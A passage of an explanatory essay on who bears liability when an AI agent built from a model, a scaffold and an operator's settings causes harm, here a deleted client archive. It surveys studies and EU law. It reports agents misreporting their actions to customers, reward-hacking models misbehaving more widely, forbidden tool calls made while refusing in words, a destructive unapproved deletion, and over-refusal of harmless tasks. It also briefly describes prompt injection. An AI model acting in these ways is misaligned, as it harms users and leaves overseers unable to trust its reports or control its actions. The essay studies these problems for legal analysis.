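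In practice insurers don't know the figures yet, and the figures change whenever M updates its model. Insurers could also face many claims at once. Motor insurers mostly deal with crashes that happen one at a time, but a bad update to a popular model might make thousands of agents delete the wrong folders on the same night. An insurer that covered many of those agents could fail just when its customers needed it.

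Interface also proposes five levels of agent autonomy to help decide who is liable. At the lowest level, the user directs narrow tasks and remains largely responsible. At the highest, the agent acts with minimal human intervention, and more of the liability moves to developers and providers. The reasoning is that liability should follow control, as it does when a British driver hands over to an authorised self-driving system.

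This is a problem for agents like O's, because O could raise the level itself. O made its agent more autonomous by leaving the approval prompts off, and a rule based only on the level would benefit O by moving liability to M and S. The British scheme guards against this by protecting the person in the driving seat only while they use a feature that the government has authorised and a named entity is responsible for. They can lose the protection if they deliberately interfere with the equipment so that the feature runs somewhere it shouldn't. A similar rule for agents would shift liability away from O only if M or S had agreed in advance to answer for unattended use with those settings.

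### One accountable party for each part

Companies can also assign responsibilities among themselves without waiting for a law. In May 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0*, which divides an AI system into five layers: business use, information, the application, the platform and the model. Under the framework, each component should have "exactly one accountable party".

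The framework's main example is a chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. The model provider is accountable for the model's weakness to such attacks and for documenting it. The platform provider is accountable for keeping customers' systems separate. The application developer is accountable for the controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot should have classified the data and decided what the chatbot could reach. The framework is meant to replace arguments about fault with a list of the controls that failed and the party that has to fix each one.

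Applied to the archive, the framework would make S primarily responsible for safety controls around tool calls, because S supplies the scaffold. O would be responsible for the agent's access to clients' files, and M for testing the model and describing its limits. This is a sensible division of labour, and if the parties had agreed to it beforehand, one of them might well have noticed that nobody had set up an approval step. But the framework doesn't determine who compensates the client. If all three parties failed at their own parts, the client would be back where the table above started, with fault to divide and S unable to pay.

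The principle of one accountable party also weakens for the most autonomous agents. At L4 and L5 on the framework's own scale, which starts at L0, the agent platform's provider shares accountability for the agent's behaviour with the application developer. At L5, CoSAI advises organisations to demand contract clauses that make the provider accountable for the results. A large bank can probably get such a clause from its supplier, but O got its scaffold from S under a licence that disclaims everything.

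### Free software and advance approval

Advance approval requires an applicant, and free software often doesn't have one. OpenClaw's hundreds of contributors won't apply for certification together, and S has no reason to apply. If Australia's planned rule covered agents, O would have committed an offence by installing S's scaffold, and so would every hobbyist who installed it at home.

It is also unclear what a regulator would approve. Inspecting S's code would reveal little about O's storage system, and approval could quickly go out of date because O can change its agent completely by editing one line. The British government has asked when a change to a vehicle's software should require a new authorisation, a question that is already hard for cars. Laws can avoid these difficulties by putting duties on large developers, as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act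 and New York's RAISE Act do. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this may miss capable agents from smaller organisations, and S is a very small one.

The best reply is to approve the person who will be responsible for the agent rather than the agent's code. Since Australia's certified corporation needn't be the original maker, S could keep giving the scaffold away. A firm that wanted to run it unattended on other people's files would have to register as the responsible party and show that it had insurance, or pay a hosting company such as Kilo to take on that role. People who used an agent only on their own files could be exempt, which would cover most hobbyists but not the pensioner with a neighbour's photographs in a shared folder.

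Enforcement would be patchy. M could ask business customers for a registration number before serving an agent that runs unattended, but nobody could ask that of a person running a downloaded model at home. Compulsory motor insurance is also enforced imperfectly, and in Britain insurers jointly fund a body that compensates the victims of uninsured drivers. A similar fund for agents could pay O's client even if nobody had registered or insured the agent, although careful operators would then be paying for harm caused by careless ones.

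## What experiments show about how scaffolds change a model's risks

The 20%, 30% and 50% shares of fault in the €40,000 example are made up. A court would need a basis for setting real ones, and the lawyers might use experiments that compare how the same model behaves with and without a scaffold, or in several different scaffolds.

A scaffold can raise a model's risks in three ways. It can make the model more capable, including at harmful tasks. It can weaken habits that the developer trained into the model, especially refusing harmful requests. It can also give the model access to things such as O's storage system. These effects can occur separately, and they suggest that different people are responsible. If S's loop turns a mediocre hacker into a good one, S has added a capability that M never sold. If a model stops refusing whenever anybody attaches tools to it, that points to M, as the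 broken shield pointed to the post-hole digger's makers. The model's access depends mostly on O, who supplies the passwords.

### How much ability a scaffold adds

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the same questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. Each model ran in three scaffolds. ReAct is a plain loop that alternates reasoning and tool calls, the second scaffold divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third writes a plan and then carries it out. Changing only the scaffold changed the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by up to 28 percentage points on the harder questions. On those questions, the planner-actor-rater scaffold beat ReAct for Anthropic's models but not for Google's or OpenAI's, so a developer who has tested a scaffold with one company's model knows rather little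 about how it will perform with another's.

Programming tests often show smaller gaps. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro under a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds running the same model, and only the largest was clearly more than chance. The number of tokens (the fragments of text that developers charge for) used per solved task varied far more, by up to 40 times. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 needed 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 needed about 3.6 million in all three scaffolds. A scaffold that uses fewer tokens lets someone with a fixed budget make more attempts, which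 matters for tasks like searching for security holes, where one success may be enough.

Researchers disagree about whether better models make the scaffold less important. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% on SWE-bench Verified, an older programming test, depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. *Beyond the Model* (2026) also finds that elaborate scaffolds generally help less as models improve, perhaps because a strong model can solve most of the tasks with a simple scaffold. Starace, whose 28-point gap came from an Opus model newer than 4.5, doubts that the gap will always shrink.

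The choice of test may explain part of the disagreement, since a scaffold can add little when the model already solves three quarters of a test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently models rank across different scaffolds. On a scale where 1 is full agreement between the rankings, the result was about 0.85 for one test and 0.15 for another.

M could use the 28 points to argue that its own tests couldn't have revealed what its model would do in S's scaffold. That argument is weaker when a plain loop does nearly as well as an elaborate scaffold, and weaker still when the better scaffold is the developer's own, as Claude Code was in the comparison above. These differences don't matter much in the archive case, because any of these models can write the command that deletes a folder.

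### The same questions through three scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether scaffolds change how safely models answer questions. Gringras put 2,617 questions to six models, directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 scored answers after excluding faulty records. The questions came from four benchmarks, which test whether a model relies on stereotypes, repeats common misconceptions, agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses (sycophancy), or refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous (over-refusal).

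The ReAct scaffold gave the model a calculator, a scratchpad and a way to search its own prompt. In the multi-agent scaffold, one copy of the model answered the question, a second copy criticised the answer, and the first could then revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split the question into smaller ones, answered those in separate calls, and combined the results in a last call. Gringras had decided in advance to treat scores less than 2 points apart as practically the same.

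The table gives each model's rate of safe answers when Gringras asked directly, and the change in percentage points under each scaffold. (Gemini's figures leave out sycophancy.)

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
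| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All six | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

On average, then, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold made no practical difference. Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Much of that loss arose because three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. Gringras logged 150 of these runs. The options appeared in 75 of the original questions, but in none of the prompts for the first sub-question, three for the second and five for the third. The intermediate calls therefore answered an open question, and the last call had to match their answers to options that had not been in their prompts.

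Gringras then put the options back for 200 questions. Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers when asked directly and 157 through map-reduce, and it gave 186 with the options restored. GPT-5.2's count fell from 176 to 146, then rose to 158. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the five models tested, and none of it for the fifth, Llama 4.

This is the clearest case in these experiments for blaming the scaffold developer. Suppose O's employee had written "free up space, but leave the clients' folders alone", and S's scaffold had passed on only the first half. M's model would have followed the instruction it received, and nobody could have found the fault by testing the model alone.

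The averages also hide large changes in opposite directions for individual models. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 49% of the sycophancy questions when Gringras asked them directly, but in only 32.2% under map-reduce. Llama 4 rose from 11% to 29.8%, and the average over the five models in that test barely changed. Gringras noticed that Opus included details such as the user's politics or stated opinions in at least one sub-question for about half of the test questions, compared with about a quarter for Llama, and that models gave in more often when this happened. This is a plausible cause, though the experiment wasn't designed to prove it.

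The scaffold's wording also affected accuracy. In a follow-up test, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only how strongly the scaffold told the model to look for bias. The strongest version cut Mistral's accuracy on the stereotype questions by 22 points and Opus's by 2.3. Models became more likely to answer that they couldn't tell, even when the passage contained the answer. A scaffold developer can write such an instruction in a few minutes and may not realize that its effect on accuracy depends so much on the model.

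Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, but the map-reduce loss is still 5.6 points when Opus is excluded. None of the four benchmarks involves a harmful action, which is a more serious limit for questions of liability. The models answered questions, and the ReAct scaffold called a tool in only about a quarter of its runs.

The type of scaffold explained just 0.5% of the variation in the scores, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. S's lawyer might still find this result useful, but the percentages don't measure shares of blame, only how scores varied on four tests in which the models had nothing to damage.

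### Refusing in words and acting with tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested models' actions directly. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and presented each request as plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus wording that pressed the model to comply. The tools could perform actions such as changing a student's grade or retrieving a patient's record. Fixed rules marked a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it asked for protected data or left out a required approval.

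All five models had openly published weights. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of the 384 harmful requests in chat, or about 289. With tools and ordinary wording, it made an unsafe call for 52% of the requests it had refused, or about 150. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, 10%. Under the pressing wording, Qwen's rate rose to 66%, while the other four models stayed at 35% or below.

A low rate of unsafe actions doesn't always mean that a model acts safely. Under ordinary wording, Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Its rate was low because it often did nothing.

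These models are fairly small, but *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found the same problem in six leading models, which attempted forbidden tool calls while refusing in text. Changing the standing instructions in that study shifted tool-call safety by 21 to 57 points, depending on the model. In Gupta and colleagues' test, safety reminders cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Google's Gemma 3, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. S or O usually writes those instructions, so each can take an easy precaution that helps a good deal with some models but leaves a large problem with others.

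These findings can look inconsistent with Gringras's small average effects, but the tests measured different things. Gringras gave the models more steps and little to act on. Gupta and colleagues used almost no scaffold at all, with no planning and no memory, and gave the models tools that could carry out the harmful request. Together the results suggest that a loop doesn't by itself do much to a model's safety habits, whereas the chance to act often does. (The versions with tools also named the tools in the request, so some of the effect may come from the wording.)

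In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which part of an agent's prompt makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model, refused 58% of harmful requests when set up as a chatbot, but only 3% of the same requests when set up as an agent. They then measured a signal inside the model that is associated with refusal, and scored how well it separated harmful requests from harmless ones, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

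In chat, Llama scored 0.93. Adding a description of the agent's role did not change this score, while instructions for using tools lowered it slightly to 0.89 and descriptions of the tools lowered it to 0.74. Adding a similar amount of harmless text to a chat prompt gave 0.92, so the prompt's length did not cause the drop. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

Tool descriptions are normally written in a structured, machine-readable format. The score recovered to 0.89 when Pan and colleagues rewrote them as plain text with the same meaning, but only to 0.78 when they kept the format and replaced the meaningful words with nonsense. The format therefore seems to matter more than what the tools do. They suggest that training a model to use tools teaches it to treat this format as a cue to act.

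Gringras cites an older result that fits this explanation. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to game their training rewards and then began to misbehave more widely. According to Gringras, safety training based on human feedback did not prevent that misbehaviour when the models moved from chat to agent tasks. Good behaviour taught mostly through conversations may not carry over reliably to other settings.

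This evidence favours holding M responsible. A scaffold developer who connects tools in the usual way has to use the usual format, and Pan and colleagues took theirs from each model's own template. Using that format doesn't involve tampering with the model's safeguards. If M trains a model to respond to it and sells the model for tool use, the weaker refusals are part of what M sold, and M can measure them before release. S bears more responsibility if M published the problem and a remedy and S ignored them.

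### One model in several science scaffolds

Scaffold developers can't always rely on that argument, because some scaffolds weaken refusals far more than others. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put 50 harmful chemistry requests to OpenAI models with and without five scaffolds built for scientific research. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.2 on undisguised requests. A request counts as answered if the model gave a harmful reply in at least one of three tries. The other column gives the model's accuracy on 50 hard science questions.

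| Scaffold | Science questions correct | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 2% |
| STELLA | 76% | 2% |
| Biomni | 70% | 24% |
| ChemToolAgent | 68% | 20% |
| DrugAgent | 28% | 72% |

The scaffolds affected the model's scientific ability and its safety differently. STELLA made the model better at science without making it more likely to help with harmful requests. DrugAgent made it much more likely to help with them but much worse at science, so some of its harmful answers may have been useless. An AI model judged those answers, and Lee and colleagues say a separate evaluation would be needed to establish whether they were correct and usable.

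A developer who built an agent on DrugAgent could hardly claim that every scaffold would have done the same. But the model mattered just as much. With the newer GPT-6-Luna, the bare model answered 4% of the open requests, and none of the five scaffolds raised that figure. In a lawsuit over harm from DrugAgent running on GPT-5.2, the injured person could argue that a different scaffold would have refused, or that a better-trained model would have, and both arguments might be correct. If so, the agent's developer and the model's developer would both have caused the harm under the usual test, which is whether it would have happened without the defendant's mistake.

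Lee and colleagues don't know which parts of the scaffolds caused the change. In a separate test with adversarial prompts, switching off tools or memory in two of the scaffolds made little consistent difference. A court therefore couldn't yet find out what DrugAgent's programmers should have written instead.

### Mistakes at a simulated bank

O's employee didn't ask for anything harmful, so the archive is more like an experiment on ordinary rule-breaking. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) built a simulated bank with a long operations manual. He ran four open-weight models in five scaffolds on 156 customer requests, for a total of 3,120 conversations. The customers were ordinary people, sometimes impatient, who wanted to do things like get a refund or withdraw from a loan. The tools for changing accounts worked whenever a model called them, so forbidden actions took effect.

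Averaged over the models, the scaffolds differed only modestly, with 87.3% to 92.1% of cases handled correctly. One model, a version of Qwen, got 93.6% right when a second copy of itself reviewed each action, but 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having the whole manual in its prompt. It ranked first among the four models in the first setup and last in the second. Another model hardly changed. Huyut couldn't quite rule out chance as the reason for the differences between models, but a bank that chose its model from tests in one scaffold could still end up with the wrong one.

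Some failures didn't depend on the scaffold. The models often miscounted days and let customers withdraw from loans after the 14-day limit had passed. They handled 66.7% of these loan cases correctly in a plain loop and the same share with the reviewer, which presumably miscounted too. Errors like this come from the model, as does misreading the date on which somebody last opened a folder. S still bears some responsibility, though, because a few lines of ordinary code can count days reliably, and Huyut recommends putting such checks in the scaffold.

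Huyut's most useful finding for lawyers is that an agent's messages can be unreliable evidence of what it did. In about 26% of the 287 conversations with a violation, the agent told the customer that it had not done what it had just done. Typically, it cancelled a loan after the deadline and then, when the customer asked for an exception, apologised that the deadline had passed. One scaffold required the model to list its actions before writing its message. In several cases, the model corrected its date calculation in the message after it had already listed the wrong action.

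The customers' second messages were scripted to follow a refusal, which may have encouraged the denials. Even so, someone who checked only the conversations would have recorded these cases as correct refusals. If O had saved the agent's cheerful messages but not its commands, the client might have struggled to prove what happened to the archive.

### Scaffolds that add safety

The reviewer in Huyut's bank cut the share of conversations with a violation from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the agents refuse more legitimate requests. Adding it took about 1.8 times as much input text. If a reviewer also caught a third of O's bad deletions, it would save about €27 of the €80 expected loss per clean-up, and the extra model calls would probably cost much less than that. This estimate assumes that a result from banking rules carries over to old folders, which is a guess.

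*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect from a scaffold called MOSAIC. It tells the model to make a plan, then, if it seems necessary, check the plan for dangers such as irreversible effects, and finally act or refuse. Refusal is one of the tools the model can call. The researchers couldn't retrain OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, so the results for those two models show the effect of the scaffold alone.

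Without MOSAIC, GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks. With it, GPT-4o refused 92% and GPT-5 refused 91%. Neither model refused any harmless tasks without MOSAIC, but with it GPT-4o refused 19% of them and GPT-5 refused 24%. The agents were also scored from 0 to 1 on how far they carried out the harmful tasks. MOSAIC lowered this score from 0.31 to 0.07 for GPT-4o and from 0.11 to 0.06 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's refusals prevented less harm than the jump to 91% suggests.

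Needless refusals cost money. Suppose MOSAIC stopped a fifth of O's clean-ups and an employee spent 15 minutes, or about €10, doing each of those by hand. Over 500 clean-ups, that would cost €1,000. One clean-up in 500 causes a €40,000 loss, so the scaffold would pay for itself if it had a better than one-in-40 chance of stopping that one. But the test used tasks with an obviously bad purpose, and the model might not refuse to delete an old folder, which looks harmless.

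Agarwal and colleagues added training to the scaffold for four open-weight models, with uneven results. Qwen2.5-7B's score for carrying out harmful tasks halved. Microsoft's Phi-4, which had been refusing 43% of harmless tasks, became more useful but less safe, as its refusal rate on harmful tasks fell from 94% to 88%. The training tended to correct each model's worst weakness, which for Phi-4 was excessive caution.

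Pan and colleagues also used their finding to build a safeguard. A first call screens the request using plain-text descriptions of the tools, and only requests that pass go on to the normal agent. This raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests across four models from 23.8% to 70.6%. The safeguard needs no access to the model's internals, so S could add it without M's help.

These results weaken the excuse that only M can make an agent safe. They don't show that S was careless to leave such checks out, particularly if S wrote the scaffold before anyone had published them. A scaffold developer who removed a working check to make the agent faster would be much harder to excuse.

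### What the tools can reach

None of these agents could do real damage, because Gupta and colleagues scored the tool calls without carrying them out and Huyut's bank was simulated. Outside the laboratory, a model that behaves exactly as it does in a chat window can still do harm if someone connects it to the wrong storage system.

Tools that read web pages or emails also expose a model to prompt injection. Shahriar and colleagues estimate that about half of the attacks in the research they surveyed are specific to agents. Another 40% or so either also work on the model alone or become stronger because of the scaffold. Most of the attacks need no inside knowledge of the system.

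Cartagena and Teixeira tested controls that check tool calls as the agent runs. The controls reduced information leaks for all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. Such controls can compensate for a model's faults without correcting them, so removing the controls exposes all of the faults again.

The main problem with the archive was that O's password and S's default settings exposed it. M's part was the failure to check before deleting. Huyut's results suggest that models make ordinary mistakes like this at a noticeable rate, though nobody in these studies measured this particular one.

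Even with perfect measurements, the experiments couldn't supply the percentages that a jury needs, because the effects of the model and of the agent's access multiply together. If M retrained its model to issue half as many bad commands, the expected loss of €80 per clean-up would fall to €40. If O instead limited the agent's access so that nine in ten bad commands failed, the loss would fall to €8, and with both changes it would fall to €4. M's retraining therefore saves €40 per clean-up if O has left its storage open, but only €4 if O has restricted it, so the model has no fixed share of the danger. In a negligence claim, the experiments are more useful as evidence of how much harm a particular precaution would have prevented.

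## When EU law treats added autonomy as a change that moves responsibility

A scaffold can change a model's behaviour a good deal, but under EU law this seldom makes the scaffold's builder responsible in the model developer's place. The tests in the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive depend mostly on what the agent is for, whose name is on it and how much somebody retrained the model. The Act assigns regulatory duties and the Directive covers compensation for injured people, so a firm can be responsible under one and not the other.

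### Name, modification and purpose

The AI Act's heaviest duties for AI systems fall on providers of high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is meant for a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, education or border control, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Providers have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements.

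Article 25 extends these duties to people further down the chain. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it does any of three things:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
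- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

None of these mentions autonomy. The invented examples below show how far autonomy and the three triggers can come apart.

| What a firm does | More autonomy? | New provider of a high-risk system? |
|---|---|---|
| Switches off the approval prompts on a file clean-up agent | Yes | No |
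| Puts its own name on a vendor's hiring system | No | Yes, though a contract can allocate the duties differently |
| Lets a hiring system reject applicants without human review, which its assessment didn't foresee | Yes | Probably |
| Uses a general chat assistant to rank job applicants, with a manager approving every decision | No | Yes |

The last example resembles one in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for CERRE, a think tank on regulation. In that example, a company licenses a chat system, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system by giving the chat system a new purpose, even though it hasn't altered the system technically.

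Autonomy matters more when the system is already high-risk. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that wasn't foreseen in the original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. Human oversight is one of those requirements, so removing the human reviewer from a hiring system could easily count. Schnurr lists agent scaffolding, external tools and revised system prompts among the changes that may alter a system's risks. But if the vendor's assessment already covered an unattended mode, a customer who switches it on probably hasn't made a substantial modification. Vendors therefore have some choice between doing a broad assessment at the start and leaving customers to repeat the assessment later.

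O's clean-up agent isn't for any of the listed uses, so Article 25 doesn't apply to it. O might still be the agent's provider under the Act's basic definition, which covers anyone who builds an AI system and puts it into service under their own name. But the provider of a system that isn't high-risk has few duties, mainly about transparency, and none of them would have saved the archive.

The high-risk duties haven't started yet because the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market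 when the duties start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Adding an agent loop to an old hiring tool in 2028 could be such a change.

### What the original provider still owes

When a new provider takes over, the original one stops being the provider of that specific system but normally has to help its successor. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. For example, if M knew that its model miscounts days, it would have to tell a firm that had turned M's assistant into a hiring tool. This partly addresses Gardhouse and colleagues' complaint about what suppliers disclose.

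M can avoid the duty if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A firm that ignores the restriction becomes the provider but has no right under this paragraph to M's documents. That may be fair to M, but it is worse for job applicants, who face a system that its new provider may not understand.

Schnurr points out several things the text leaves open. It isn't clear where M has to put the restriction, or whether M must also back it up with technical safeguards. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. That paragraph has no exemption for suppliers that prohibited high-risk use, so M might escape one duty to cooperate but still have a similar one.

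That paragraph exempts people who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence, as S did. S therefore doesn't have to sign an agreement with anyone who puts the scaffold into a high-risk system. But the exemption excludes general-purpose AI models, so a developer that publishes the weights of such a model can't rely on it, even though the developer may not know who has downloaded them. Even with a hosted model, Schnurr finds no direct duty on the modifier to notify the original provider, and doubts that a provider with thousands of customers could monitor every use.

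### A third of the training compute

The rules are different for models. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm article, says the AI Act doesn't settle who has to comply when somebody modifies a general-purpose model. The European Commission tried to fill this gap with guidelines in July 2025. Under them, whoever modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the changes use more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission says they will guide how it uses the enforcement powers it has had since 2 August 2026.

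Suppose M trained its model with 3×10²⁵ operations, which puts the threshold at 10²⁵. A customer who wants the model to write like an insurance company might fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on the company's letters. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens in the training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 100 million tokens of letters, that comes to 6×10¹⁹ operations, or about 1/170,000 of the threshold.

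S's scaffold adds no training at all. S could rewrite the loop every week and connect 50 new tools, and the total would still be zero. (Running an agent uses a lot of computing power, but running a model isn't training it.)

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, as O wouldn't with a hosted model, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3×10²⁴. Ordinary fine-tuning also uses far less compute than that.

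The guidelines use compute as a proxy for a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It is a poor proxy when the change comes from a scaffold. By changing only the scaffold, Starace shifted one model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points without any training compute. A small round of fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals would also fall well below the threshold, although it could matter much more for safety than a compute-heavy round that teaches the model Finnish.

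There is still a good reason to leave scaffolds out of this test. The provider of a general-purpose model has to document how it trained the model, which M knows and S doesn't. M remains the model's provider however many scaffolds others build around it. Under the Code of Practice, developers of the most capable models also commit to testing them with realistic scaffolds, so a scaffold can affect M's duties even though it doesn't transfer them to S.

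### When a disclaimer fails

A general-purpose assistant may already be high-risk because of how its provider describes it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) start from a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. If these present the system as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat it as high-risk, especially where such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

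A ban in the terms of service doesn't help a provider whose other material promotes the banned use. If M's terms ban use in recruitment but its website has a video of a satisfied customer ranking 300 CVs, the ban fails. It would work if M's terms, sales pages, examples and documentation all clearly and concretely ruled out recruitment.

This affects M's customers too, because Article 25's purpose trigger applies only to systems that weren't already high-risk. If the video makes M's assistant high-risk, a customer who uses it for recruitment hasn't changed its purpose, and M remains the provider. If M had properly excluded recruitment, that customer would become the provider, and M might also avoid its duty to cooperate.

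Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, notes that under the draft a system can be high-risk even if a person reviews its output, because the review doesn't change what the system is for. It adds that the Commission would assess linked agents as a single system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. A company couldn't avoid the rules by having one agent summarise CVs, another score the summaries and a third send the rejection letters.

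Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026. In September the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on its help desk for the Act, still presented them as drafts. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, writes that the Commission has promised the final version by the end of 2026, but *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, an article by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says there is no formal timetable.

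According to the draft, the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that will explain in more detail when each of the three triggers applies. Those guidelines will probably matter more for agents than this draft.

### An agent that starts doing recruitment

Those guidelines will have to address a problem that Schnurr describes. The provider of a chat system that isn't sold for high-risk uses adds planning and tool use so that the system can act by itself. A company then connects it to software used across the organisation. The agent may now contribute to a high-risk purpose even though nobody deployed it for that purpose.

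Suppose an office manager tells such an agent to clear an inbox that includes 60 job applications. The agent compares them with the job advertisement, forwards the best ten to the manager and sends rejections to the other 50. A tool built to do this would be high-risk. But the provider never offered the agent for recruitment, and the manager only wanted an empty inbox, so it is hard to say that either changed the agent's purpose. Schnurr concludes that the purpose trigger is "not well-suited" to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

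The draft guidelines narrow this gap. If the provider hasn't consistently excluded recruitment, the Commission would treat its system as high-risk from the beginning, and the provider would owe the duties. If the provider has excluded recruitment everywhere, however, it may have done enough to avoid them, and the manager's firm can say that it never decided to use AI for hiring. Then 50 people have lost their chance at a job, and possibly nobody had to test the system for bias or keep the records that would show why. (EU data protection law separately restricts important decisions made by machines alone, so the applicants may have a complaint under that.)

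Ordinary office use raises a milder version of the same difficulty. Schnurr imagines human resources staff who rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare them systematically. If such use is enough to change the assistant's purpose, many employers will become providers of high-risk systems without noticing.

General-purpose assistants also lack a baseline against which to measure a change. One can compare a change to a certified hiring system with what its original assessment covered, but a general-purpose assistant never had such an assessment.

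An update to one system can also affect how another behaves. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates the risk of surgery, and its vendor releases a routine update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A second system uses those estimates to decide when to raise an alarm about a patient recovering on the ward. Its alarms may become less reliable, although nobody has changed that system. M could affect O's agent in the same way by updating the model. It isn't obvious which change a regulator should call the substantial modification, or who should answer for it.

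### The case for leaving the tests alone

The European Commission considers the Act's existing definitions of AI systems and models sufficient to cover agents. A model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can decide whether the Commission designates it as a model with systemic risk, which gives its developer heavier duties. On this approach, the Act addresses a model's capacity for dangerous independent action by regulating M, and focuses on a particular agent when somebody intends it for a sensitive use.

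Autonomy alone is also a poor guide to danger. An agent that renames holiday photographs overnight is more autonomous than an assistant that helps a manager turn down job applicants, but the applicants have more to lose. If switching off approval prompts were enough to make someone a high-risk provider, every hobbyist who did so by editing one line of OpenClaw's settings would need a conformity assessment. California's Level 3 threshold for cars largely avoids this problem.

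Schnurr makes a related argument about updates. AI companies change their systems constantly, and a very broad idea of substantial modification could discourage them, and their customers, from making improvements. Schnurr would therefore normally leave routine changes out. As a possible safeguard, the authorities could require a periodic check on whether many small changes had added up to a large one. O might drop the approval prompt for one kind of command each week, for example, and have an entirely unattended agent by the end of the year. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. The views are Schnurr's own, but companies like these would benefit from a narrow test.)

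These arguments are convincing for the clean-up agent. They are weaker for the inbox, where the use is sensitive and the firm falls outside the rules only because it made no deliberate decision. The Commission could address such cases without making autonomy a general trigger, for instance by treating a firm as having chosen recruitment if it gives an unattended agent both access to job applications and the power to answer them. The firm could avoid the provider's duties by blocking the replies. The rule would need careful drafting, since most office inboxes occasionally receive an unsolicited CV.

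Supporters of the present tests can add that the AI Act was never meant to compensate anyone, so the client has to recover the €40,000 by other means, whatever Article 25 covers.

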